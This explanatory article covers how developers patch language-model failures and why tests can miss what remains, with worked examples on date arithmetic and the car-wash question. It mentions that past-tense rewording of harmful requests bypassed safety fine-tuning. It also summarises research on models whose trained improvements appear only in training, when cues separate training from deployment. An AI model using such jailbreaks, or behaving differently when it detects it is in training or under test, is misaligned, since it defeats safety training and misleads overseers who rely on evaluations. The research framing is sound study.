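# Patching Known Failures in Language Models and the Failures That Tests Miss

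## What does it mean to patch a model's failure?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, as are AI agents, which can browse the web, run code or send messages. Some of the models' failures are wrong answers, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" or advising someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash. Others are harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to commit a crime when a user words the request in a certain way.

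Developers patch many of these failures. A *patch* is a change to a model, or to the system around it, made to remove a failure that someone has already observed. The word comes from ordinary software, where a patch replaces faulty lines of code. Patching a language model is difficult largely because most of what it does is not written in lines of code that a developer could replace.

### How a model acquires its behaviour

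A language model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training algorithm sets, whereas programmers write the steps of an ordinary program by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works through examples and, where it makes mistakes, the algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's connections to improve its performance.

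Training begins with *pretraining*, in which developers have the model repeatedly predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" that has broad knowledge but doesn't consistently answer questions helpfully.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might supply several thousand questions, each with the answer that a good assistant would give, and the model learns to produce similar answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers, and the algorithm rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Answers can be judged by people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of whether they are correct. Developers call all training after pretraining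 *post-training*, and they typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specification. After release, they gather complaints and fine-tune the model again, which avoids a new pretraining run.

Many patches are another repetition of that loop. Others are outside the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests before they reach it.

### Why nobody can edit the faulty line

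Suppose a payroll program applies last year's tax rate. A programmer can find the line with the rate, correct it, and trace which other parts of the program use that number. Developers can rarely fix a language model's errors this way. A model has billions or trillions of parameters, and Bengio and colleagues explain that it represents information in a highly distributed way, so researchers struggle to isolate the parts responsible for a particular behaviour. Developers instead choose new training examples, and the training algorithm determines which weights change.

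Any patch has to determine when it applies and how it changes the model's behaviour. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) explicitly separates these two parts and criticises both of the usual patching methods. Hand-written rules that match patterns in the text are brittle. For example, a rule that looks for the word "refund" misses a message that says "I want my money back". Fine-tuning on additional data is prone to shortcuts, meaning that the model can learn to rely on a surface feature that the examples happen to share.

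In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced one such shortcut to the training data of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of that data. It included about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. Roughly 250 of them asked when somebody invented a thing that he did not invent ("When did James Watt invent the airplane?"), and the sample answer corrected the mistake. The trained model wrongly applied the same kind of correction to true attributions in that format, denying, for example, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

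The researchers then trained models on altered mixtures of data. False denials became rarer when they removed the invention examples, and also when they added examples with true attributions. Developers can therefore sometimes find and remove the cause of an unwanted side effect, although these experiments changed only the supervised fine-tuning and did not include a full run of reinforcement learning. The problem is not limited to small open models. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct result.

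The visible sign of a failure can also mislead about its cause. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) followed OLMo2-1B, a small open model, through reinforcement learning on school-level arithmetic word problems. About 7% of the model's later attempts contained certain five-word sequences, most of which expressed self-correction, such as "Let's recheck". Attempts with such a sequence succeeded 24% of the time, against 44% for the rest. The paper attributes this to the model not having learned what to do after announcing a recheck, rather than to a lack of self-correction in pretraining, where tens of thousands of documents matched each phrase. If that is right, a patch that only stopped the model from writing the phrase would remove a sign of the weakness without fixing it.

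### What a test score covers

Developers usually check whether a patch worked with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for measuring and comparing models. Every benchmark's items come from a *test distribution*, which is the range of possible inputs and their frequencies. The frequencies matter because if half the items in a medical benchmark concern heart disease and two concern skin complaints, the overall score depends very little on how well a model handles skin complaints.

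A *held-out test* is a test whose items the developer used neither to train the model nor to choose between versions of it. The second condition is easy to break. A team that tries thirty versions of a patch and keeps the highest-scoring one has fitted the patch to the test, even if no test item entered the training data. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Pretraining uses so much of the internet that contamination can happen by accident, and Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not currently track or disclose it.

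A held-out test can overstate a model's ability even when none of its examples appear in the training data. For decades, researchers in language processing randomly split one collection of data into training and test sets. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, report that scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Meanwhile, many studies found high-scoring models that relied on simple heuristics or memory and did badly when the data changed in genre, topic or format. Those models were far weaker than today's, but a random split still makes the test resemble the training data, whether or not it resembles what users will ask.

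### Three ways for a case to be new

Researchers call a case *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it differs from a specified body of training or test data in wording, subject or circumstances. The term means little unless that data is specified, because a model pretrained on much of the internet has been trained on almost everything in some form. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model only on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then inserting typos into the same kind of story. Typos are almost certainly new to that model, but nobody can be that sure an input is new to a commercial chatbot.

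Hupkes and colleagues classify studies by the stage at which the distribution shift occurs, for example between pretraining data and test data, or between fine-tuning data and test data. For a patch, it is often most useful to compare the test data with the patch's own fine-tuning examples. Questions about bankruptcy may be common in the pretraining data and still be out of distribution (OOD) relative to a patch of 2,000 physics problems.

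Even rewording a known task can make a model fail. A model that has learned to refuse when a user asks how to make a certain poison may still answer when asked how people used to make it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting harmful requests into the past tense bypassed safety fine-tuning. Accuracy on mathematics problems can also drop significantly when someone inserts irrelevant information into the question.

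A new case can also involve a different subject. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to stop inventing references in medical answers, and a user then asks it about shipping law. The model may invent references again if the fine-tuning taught it something about medicine rather than about references. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can degrade abruptly when the input switches to a different language or highly specialised jargon.

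Circumstances can also be new when the model's role changes, though the wording and the subject may both be familiar. For example, a developer trains a model only in chat, where it learns to recommend a backup before anyone deletes files. The developer then connects it to a tool for deleting files, and a user asks it to free some disk space. The model now has to make the backup itself, which chat training never rewarded. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists tools, laws, prompt styles and users among the new things that a deployed language model encounters.

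A patch might still work when the wording changes but fail with a new tool. Anyone who claims that a fix "generalises" therefore needs to state what it generalises to.

### The argument, and what it depends on

The concern about patching can be set out in five steps.

1. Developers learn of failures from tests and from users' reports.
2. They patch the failures that they have found.
3. They run their tests again, and the scores improve, because the tests contain the failures that the patches addressed.
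4. Failures that no test item triggers and no user has reported receive no patch, and they leave no mark on the score.
5. A model can therefore pass its developer's tests and still fail in use, at a rate that the tests do not reveal.

Some of this argument is generally accepted. Murray and colleagues observe that companies typically discover the full range of a model's failures only after deployment, as its users grow in number and variety. The argument's practical importance depends on the size of the effect, and an example with invented figures helps show what determines that size. In the example, a firm patches a customer-service chatbot that handles refunds badly.

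| Type of question | Share of test | Share of real use | Error rate before patch | Error rate after patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50% | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| Deliveries | 50% | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Customs duties | 0% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

The overall error rate is the average of the error rates for each type of question, weighted by that type's share of all questions. The patch lowers it from 12% to 3% on the test and from 15.6% to 8.4% in real use. This has helped customers, but errors in real use are nearly three times as frequent as the test suggests, and the test score does not reflect the customs problem at all.

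The gap between the error rates in testing and in use would be smaller under different assumptions. If the work on refunds had also halved the errors on customs questions, the error rate in use would be 5.4%. If customers never asked about customs and divided their questions equally between refunds and deliveries, both rates would be 3%. The argument therefore depends on two empirical premises, that fixes do not carry over well to untested cases and that tests do not resemble use.

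*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes one way a patch could fail to carry over from training to deployment. A model may have different patterns of behaviour for different conditions, and post-training on a curated set of tasks may change which pattern it expresses without changing the patterns themselves. If the model picks up cues that distinguish training from deployment, the improvement can appear only in training. The researchers deliberately built such a mixture of patterns into a model before applying reinforcement learning, so their result supports the possibility but doesn't estimate how common it is.

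In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a million real queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They fine-tuned smaller models on English prompts from one period, user group or place, and compared each with a model fine-tuned on prompts from the same setting as the test. Another language model judged which reply was better. The model trained on prompts from a different setting lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the difference was between user groups. Losing a comparison doesn't mean the answer was wrong, since the judge may have only slightly preferred the other reply, and these models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, may be affected more by such shifts than the largest ones. Still, the study gives good reason to think that what people ask varies a great deal between groups and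 changes over time, while a fixed benchmark stays the same.

A test can also cover the right subjects but miss the behaviour that matters. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet these models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

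Those who expect less trouble reply that training can teach skills as well as examples, and that a patch for one failure may prevent many others that nobody has listed. *From Approximation to Emergence* acknowledges that broad pretraining often improves transfer to new data. They can also point out that leading systems now pass professional licensing exams and write working software, neither of which they could do reliably in late 2022, and that Bengio and colleagues themselves judge AI systems to be getting more reliable overall.

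For an automatic test, somebody has to think of the test case beforehand and decide what counts as a good answer. A person who reads a model's actual output can catch errors that nobody anticipated. For example, a lawyer might look up a citation in a draft and find that the case does not exist. If she reports the error, the developer has one more known failure to patch. This is much of the appeal of keeping a "human in the loop", which means having people review and approve a system's actions before it carries them out. Bengio and colleagues consider human verification of outputs still necessary in high-stakes settings such as medicine and finance. However, the lawyer only catches the error if she looks the citation up, and people tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which is known as automation bias.

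## How do developers turn a known failure into a fix?

Starting from one wrong answer in an error report, a developer usually collects similar failures, groups them by presumed cause and prepares corrected examples. The developer then mixes these examples with general data, trains the model on the mixture and tests the result. The choices made at these steps determine which failures the patch fixes.

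Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days after purchase, and customers ask its chatbot for the last day they can return an item. For a purchase on 14 February 2026, the correct answer is 16 March, because February has 28 days. The chatbot answers 14 March, and a customer who relies on it loses two days.

### Collecting and grouping the failures

By April the shop has 60 complaints about refund deadlines, all for purchases made in February. An engineer reads the conversations and sorts them by what seems to have gone wrong:

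- In 42 conversations, the chatbot added one calendar month instead of 30 days, which gives 14 March.
- In 12, it counted days but gave February 29 of them, which gives 15 March.
- In 6, its arithmetic was right, but it counted from the delivery date instead of the purchase date.

The grouping helps developers predict errors that nobody has reported. If the chatbot adds a calendar month instead of 30 days, it also gets January purchases wrong. Thirty days from 14 January is 13 February, but the chatbot would answer 14 February. Customers rarely complain about an extra day, so the shop's collection contains no such case. For purchases in April, which has 30 days, both methods give the same date, so the chatbot is right by luck.

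*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at NVIDIA, whose internal assistant serves more than 30,000 employees. Over three months, users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down. In 26 of these cases, the system had sent the question to the wrong specialised component, such as sending a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. From a sample of 250 cases, the team estimated that another 3% came from a step that rewords questions before searching for documents. The team fine-tuned a model for each of these two steps, but even perfect fixes would have left more than 90% of the complaints unresolved.

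Complaints are also a poor sample of failures. Shukla and colleagues report that few users give feedback, and that of those who do, most offer no reason and some name the wrong cause. Several of the 16 participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described restarting the conversation or switching to a different model when their corrections failed. A developer who counts only thumbs-down ratings would miss those failures, so the NVIDIA team also tracked repeated questions and abandoned sessions.

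### Preparing corrected examples

People originally wrote most of the examples for this kind of training. To train InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 presented in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers to prompts and rank the model's own answers. Today a developer can often have a language model write the examples, which is much cheaper. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), describes an open model with one mode for extended reasoning and another for short answers. Early versions failed badly at switching modes within a conversation, so the developers built a synthetic dataset that fixed the problem. When the failure is harmful behaviour, the examples may also include the ethical reasons for the right answer.

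Refund deadlines are an easy case because a short program can compute every correct answer. The shop's engineer has the program choose purchase dates and refund periods, and a language model then words the questions in different ways. Only 500 of her 2,000 examples cross the end of February. Another 1,300 cover the rest of the year, and 200 concern a warranty that lasts one calendar month, so that a purchase on 14 February is covered until 14 March.

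The additional examples guard against *overcorrection*, in which a model applies a correction to cases that don't need it. If the engineer had used only 30-day refunds from February 2026, the model could have fitted every example by taking the same date in March and adding two days. It would then answer 16 May for a purchase on 14 April, even though its old answer, 14 May, was right. The model that denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod had also overcorrected.

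### Mixing in general data

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the patch, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The same weights support many abilities, so an adjustment that improves date arithmetic can worsen translation. If the training examples contain no translation, training won't correct the damage. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the losses can extend to reasoning and safety behaviour.

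Developers usually limit forgetting by training on old material along with the new. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes mixing general instruction data with the specialised examples as standard practice. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model itself works equally well when developers don't have access to that data. Replay has limits, because a small model already trained on a very large body of text may have no capacity for new information unless it overwrites some of the old.

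Researchers have not settled how much old material is enough. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found that mixing in just 1% pretraining data prevented the model from forgetting the pretraining set. But they studied next-word prediction on text from a new field, and a model that still predicts its old text well could have lost a narrower skill, such as refusing dangerous requests. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) describes the sufficient share as still unclear. The shop's engineer has no formula, so she mixes her 2,000 examples with 18,000 general ones and relies on tests to reveal any losses.

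### Testing the patched model

After training, the engineer runs the 60 original cases, which she had kept out of the training examples. The chatbot now answers 51 of the 54 arithmetic cases correctly. It still fails all 6 cases with the wrong starting date, for which she had prepared no examples.

She then runs a regression test of 1,000 varied questions that the chatbot used to answer correctly. It gets 985 of them right, and 11 of the 15 new errors concern gift cards that are valid for one year. The patched chatbot counts a year as 365 days, which is one day short when the period includes 29 February. It says that a card bought on 14 March 2027 expires on 13 March 2028 instead of 14 March. The overall score is still 98.5% because only 20 of the questions are about gift cards, but the chatbot now gets more than half of those wrong. The engineer has to add gift-card examples and repeat the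 training and the tests.

A model can also reach a right answer through faulty working. *Time as Structure* (2026), which tested models on legal deadlines, found one that reached a correct deadline through two errors that cancelled out. The shop's chatbot could do the same by starting its count a day late and giving February an extra day. It would correctly answer 16 March, but its deadline for a purchase in April would be a day late. Developers could find such errors by reading the working in a sample of correct answers, if the chatbot writes its working out.

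At NVIDIA, Shukla and colleagues expanded a set of analysed rewording errors into 5,000 synthetic examples, trained on 80% of them and kept 10% for testing. Accuracy rose by 3.7%, but because the test questions came from the same expansion as the training questions, this is weak evidence of how well the model will handle new questions from employees.

Developers also find problems by using the model. By chatting informally with their model, Hugging Face's developers found a bug that had removed custom system prompts from the training samples. The standard metrics had missed it, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*.

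### Choosing where to make the fix

Fine-tuning is only one way the shop could repair its chatbot. The table compares six, including changing the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before every conversation.

| Place of the fix | Refund example | What it can reach | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | "Count 30 days, not one month" | Behaviour that the model can manage once told | Minutes to write, then extra text to process in every conversation |
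| Output filter | A program recomputes the date and blocks a wrong reply | Errors that a program or second model can recognise | Delay, false alarms, and blocked replies that still need an answer |
| Tool | The model calls a date calculator | Tasks with an exact procedure | Building and maintaining the tool, and teaching the model when to use it |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 corrected answers | Cases like the examples, and possibly others | Preparing data, training and retesting, with risks of forgetting and overcorrection |
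| Continued pretraining | More text that works through date problems | Missing knowledge and skills | More computing, and usually a repeat of post-training |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for each correct deadline | Skills that the model already shows in some attempts | Many attempts per question, and a reliable way to score them |

A rule in the system prompt is the quickest of these, and developers use such rules even for odd habits. OpenAI, for example, instructed a model not to bring up goblins. The effects are hard to predict. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) compared three kinds of fix on calendar problems such as clock changes and week numbers. One was a set of instructions with the time rules and the required answer format. It raised the accuracy of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, from 28% to 45% on 500 realistically worded questions. On questions generated from templates, the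 same instructions lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 41% to 36%, although far more of its answers had the right format.

Worked examples in the prompt helped some models much more. With eight examples, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 10% to 52% on the realistic questions. Models fine-tuned on about 60,000 generated examples scored 75% to 87% on the generated questions, but only 37% to 45% on the realistic ones. A developer who tested only on generated questions would have chosen fine-tuning and badly overestimated how well it worked. These were small models, and the researchers ran each condition once. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, answered 73% of the realistic questions correctly with only minimal instructions.

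A tool is the natural choice for date arithmetic. *PRIMETIME* (2025) notes that any programming language can trivially add days to a date. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives models a function that counts the days between two dates. One of its test questions asks for the number of days from 25 February to 10 March 2024. The function always returns the correct answer, which is 14 because 2024 was a leap year.

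The model still has to give the tool the right dates and use the result. In *Time as Structure*, smaller models sometimes chose the wrong event as the start of a legal deadline. The most capable model solved most of the arithmetic but could still state a deadline that contradicted its own working. In the shop, a date calculator would fix the errors behind the 54 arithmetic complaints, as long as the chatbot calls it and repeats its answer, but not those behind the 6 complaints about the starting date. An output filter would also miss a wrong starting date if it took that date from the chatbot's reply.

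Reinforcement learning depends on the model already succeeding some of the time. *Where RL Breaks* used a method on arithmetic problems in which the model makes five attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the five. If one attempt gives the correct date, 16 March, and four give 14 March, training makes the successful approach more likely. If all five are wrong, they earn the same reward and the question provides no training signal. A developer may then need to supply the missing skill another way, such as through further pretraining.

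### Supplying what pretraining lacked

Some failures persist because a model has seen too few examples of a particular kind, and more ordinary data may not help. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested this explanation on grammar. Their benchmark has 67 tests made of sentence pairs, and a model scores a point when it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. One test pairs grammatical sentences such as "It's himself that Peter blamed" with ungrammatical ones such as "It's himself that blamed Peter". Llama-3 70B, a large model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), scored only 49.6% on this test, where guessing would earn 50%.

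The researchers trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine tests on which it scored below 50%. For each test, they trained a new model from scratch, replacing 1% of the web text with machine-written documents that included the relevant construction. This added only about 3,000 sentences with that construction. Scores improved on eight of the nine tests, by 12 to 49 points. On the "himself" test, the score rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, and a model trained with only about 30 relevant sentences reached 72.3%.

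A control model was trained on the same amount of machine-written text on random subjects. It did worse than the original model on six of the nine tests, so synthetic text alone doesn't explain the improvement. But it gained 7.5 points on the "himself" test, which suggests that part of the improvement there had another source. Two of the eight improved scores stayed below 50%, and the score on the ninth test fell from 49% to 46%. The researchers suggest that test's sentences are harder because a misleading noun is close to the reflexive pronoun.

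The average over all 67 tests generally held steady or rose slightly, but some individual scores changed a great deal. Adding data for one type of question lowered the score on an unrelated test about participles from 91.4% to 74.1%. Data for another type lowered the score on a test about quantifiers, such as "at least", from 95.9% to 82.5%. Scores also rose sharply on some tests that the data did not target. The paper reports only one score per condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, the results are good evidence that a small amount of chosen data can fix a persistent weakness in a small model. To apply the same method to a commercial model, developers would have to add the data to its next pretraining run, because the models in the study learned the constructions from the start rather than through a later patch.

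In October 2026, *Where RL Breaks* tested a less compute-intensive method for existing models, including OLMo2-1B. The researchers searched public pretraining collections for passages with the phrases that marked OLMo2-1B's failed attempts at word problems, such as "Let's recheck". They continued pretraining the model on about 35 million tokens of these passages, then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same settings.

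Accuracy on the word problems rose from 59.3% without the extra pretraining to 60.6% with the targeted text. The same amount of ordinary text from the collections gave 60.0%, and a curated collection of mathematical web pages, which required no search for the model's particular failures, gave 60.7%. Repeated runs differed by about one point, so these results can't show which text was best. The paper calls a good existing collection the cheaper option. Targeting had a clearer advantage when the researchers added the text earlier in OLMo2-1B's training, giving 38.2% compared with 36.2% for ordinary text.

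Larger amounts of targeted text did not help and were sometimes harmful. At that earlier stage, one billion tokens lowered the final score from 37.4% to 33.4%. For Qwen3-4B, another open model, 35 million tokens raised the average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 37.5% to 40.5% before any reinforcement learning, but one billion tokens cut it to 18.8%. Mixing in general pretraining text, a technique called replay, did not undo the damage, so developers cannot assume that replay will work. The paper does not establish why it failed here.

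The repair also changed how often OLMo2-1B wrote the phrases. In one run, the number of attempts containing "Let's recheck" rose from 591 to 2,166, while their success rate rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. The paper argues that missing skills are easier to repair than unproductive habits like this one, and points out that Qwen3-4B's attempts containing "the inverse of A" went from never succeeding to succeeding half the time. But its appendix reports that when the researchers targeted whole sets of such phrases from Qwen3-4B's own failures, attempts containing them succeeded slightly less often than before.

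### Repairing groups of failures in advance

In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, criticise the habit of waiting for each failure and then repairing it. They object that patches for specific errors don't prevent related ones, that each further round of repair takes staff time, and that the remaining failures become rarer and harder to find.

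The paper's main example comes from driver-assistance software. A Tesla hit a parked fire truck in 2023. The paper found no later reports of such crashes and infers that the company probably patched that scenario. In 2025, a Tesla in a test knocked down child-sized dummies near a stopped school bus. The paper attributes both failures to the same root cause, a failure to stop for public service vehicles with people nearby. The example illustrates how patching one scenario could leave the root cause in place, but it hardly proves that this happened, because the patch is a guess and the cited news reports concern two different Tesla products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

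Chang and colleagues propose that developers build a *test space*, a map of the conditions in which a system has to work, from written requirements instead of past failures. Developers would place each new failure on the map and repair the system for the whole condition it falls under. In the shop, the requirement would be to count refund periods in days across any month. After the February complaints, the engineer would also check January purchases, although no customer had complained about them. Chang and colleagues admit that much of this is unsolved, including how to find all the relevant conditions and how to decide whether a weakness calls for more data or a different training method.

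They support the proposal with a mathematical model. Suppose that a system has *M* undiscovered failures, that each round of use brings up one situation at random, and that a repair succeeds with probability *p*. When *s* failures remain, the chance of finding and fixing one in a given round is *s* × *p* / *M*, so the average wait is *M* / (*s* × *p*) rounds. Adding up the waits until no failure remains gives

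(*M* / *p*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*).

With 1,000 failures and repairs that succeed half the time, this comes to about 15,000 rounds, 39% of which are spent on the last ten failures. If the failures instead fall into 100 groups of ten, and a successful repair fixes a whole group, 100 replaces 1,000 in the formula. The work then takes about 5,200 rounds, even if group repairs succeed only one time in ten.

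The advantage disappears if failures don't share causes or if group repairs are far harder. Chang and colleagues also accept that reactive repair suits urgent incidents and tasks with a short, known list of possible errors. They report no experiment with a real system, and their calculation leaves out forgetting. The calculation also assumes that a successful group repair removes every failure in the group, including unseen ones, and that a reactive repair never helps a neighbouring case. If the shop's engineer had misjudged why the chatbot answered 14 March, she could cross ten failures off her list after fixing only one.

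## How can one tell whether a fix reached the cause or only the example?

After patching a failure, a developer usually starts by repeating the question the model failed, but a right answer doesn't show that the patch removed the cause. The patch may have changed only the reply to that question, an unrelated update may have improved the model, or the model may have happened to answer well this time.

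### The same question, asked twice

In early 2022, the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, "Is it safe to walk downstairs backwards if I close my eyes?" In four tries, GPT-3 answered yes twice, answered no once, and once said it depended on whether he had a TV. When he asked twice more on 18 March, GPT-3 advised against it both times.

Other answers seemed to improve overnight. When Smith asked GPT-3 whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, it first replied that there was no definitive answer. A day later, it recommended the match. But when he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, it again gave no definite answer.

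Smith knew that contractors had written sample answers to train InstructGPT, and he inferred that people like them were rewriting GPT-3's answers to his questions. The evidence pointed that way, since the answers to his exact questions had improved but the answer to a closely related one had not. However, an OpenAI spokesperson told a reporter that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith then said he had been mistaken. OpenAI denied only the editing, so it could still have trained the model on questions like Smith's, but there is no evidence that it did.

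A general update between January and March could explain some of the improvement, and so could chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually draws one of the likely words at random, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. When one reader asked GPT-3 the campfire question several times in a row, some replies chose the match, and another said that either a match or a bat would do.

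Retesting only the questions a model got wrong makes random variation look like improvement. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and nobody changes it between tests. On the first test, it gets about 40 wrong. A critic who repeats only those 40 will see about 24 right answers, which look like repairs. If the critic also repeated the 60 questions the model got right, it would miss about 24 of them, and the overall score would be about the same as before.

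### Strawberry, cranberry and the car wash

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry", a question it had been getting wrong for years. The announcement also covered a question that had spread on social media in February, in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT had often recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

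9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* reports that ChatGPT now answered both questions correctly. But people replying to OpenAI's post showed it repeatedly counting one r in "cranberry", which has three. 9to5Google mentions an unconfirmed suspicion that OpenAI had hardcoded the two answers, or written them directly into the system. The cranberry error shows that ChatGPT still couldn't count letters reliably, but it doesn't confirm the hardcoding, because fine-tuning on a few famous examples could have left the same gap.

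Language models have difficulty with letters because they process text in tokens instead of single letters, but this difficulty can be overcome. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, had models count how often one letter occurred in a passage. GPT-4o succeeded on only 15% of the passages, even with five tries at each, whereas OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, succeeded on all of them. The test used only 20 passages of each length, but a result like o1's is much better evidence of a general ability than a correct answer about one famous word.

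The car wash question also shows how little a single try can establish. The software company Opper put the question to 53 models (Wunderlich, 2026, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On the first try, 11 correctly said to drive. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only 5 were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied. GLM-4.7 failed the first try and then succeeded on 6 out of 10. Perplexity's Sonar passed the first try and then failed all ten. Sonar's one correct answer was based on the claim that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

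Opper also had a survey firm ask 10,000 people the same question, with "drive" and "walk" as the only choices. Only 71.5% chose "drive", so a wrong answer alone is poor evidence that a system lacks ordinary common sense. Opper's article recommends giving models better context, and the company sells a product that helps customers do this. However, it has published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

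### How a variant test works

A *variant test* changes a known item so that a model cannot get the answer by remembering the original. A developer could apply this to the car wash question as follows.

1. Write down the presumed cause. Here, the model may recommend walking whenever a distance is short, without checking what has to be at the destination.
2. Write new questions that should trigger the same cause in other words or with another subject.
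3. Write questions that look almost the same as the original but have the opposite answer.
4. Have people answer all the questions, and drop any on which they disagree.
5. Put each question several times to the model as it was before the patch and to the patched model, with the same settings.

The third step guards against a patch that has merely taught the model to say "drive".

| What changes | Question | Right answer | What an error after the patch suggests |
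|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Should I walk or drive 50 m to the car wash to wash my car? | Drive | The patch fails even on its own example |
| Wording | My car is filthy and there's a car wash over the road. Do I go on foot? | No, drive | The fix depends on the original phrasing |
| Subject | Should I walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted? | Drive | The fix covers only car washes |
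| The deciding fact | Should I walk or drive 50 m to the car wash to buy a gift card? | Walk | The patch has overcorrected |
| An irrelevant detail | Should I walk or drive 50 m to the car wash to wash my grey car? | Drive | Any small addition can upset the answer |

Judging the patch requires comparing the patched model with the unpatched one. If the unpatched model already chose to drive to the tyre shop, the patch did not cause that answer.

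### A right answer that ignores the reason

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of the car wash failure so far. The researchers first tested seven open models, for which they could calculate the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". They used six prompts on each of three subjects: going to a car wash, filling a tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre. Six of the seven models preferred walking on every wording of the car wash question. Across all three subjects, those six models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly.

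The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving on 16 of its 18 prompts. It seemed to account for the need to have the car there, so the researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared the answers with those to a control question about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense for short distances and driving for long ones.

A model that had learned that the car must be at the car wash would choose to drive there with equal confidence at any distance, but none of the seven did. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in nearly the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In the six failing models, this shift was too small to change the answer over short distances, and they switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.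 GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee 10 metres away.

That success also did not carry over to Opper's test, where the same model recommended driving in only one of ten tries. The two tests used different distances and answer formats, and Opper required the model to give its reasoning. A developer who had used only one of the tests would have misjudged how the model handles the question.

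To test commercial models, Li and colleagues used 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two questions in each pair differ by a small edit that reverses the right choice. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry without a vehicle. Five people judged every question, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each question. Each model answered every question seven times.

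Let *p*₁ be the share of answers that choose the more demanding action, such as driving, when the situation requires it. Let *p*₂ be the share that choose the same action when the edit has removed the need. The paper's measure of whether the answer follows the facts is

selectivity = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0. An ordinary test with only car wash questions would give the second model 100%, and the average accuracy over the two versions, (*p*₁ + 1 − *p*₂) / 2, would give it 50%.

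| | Right when the need is present | Right when the need is removed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93.3% |

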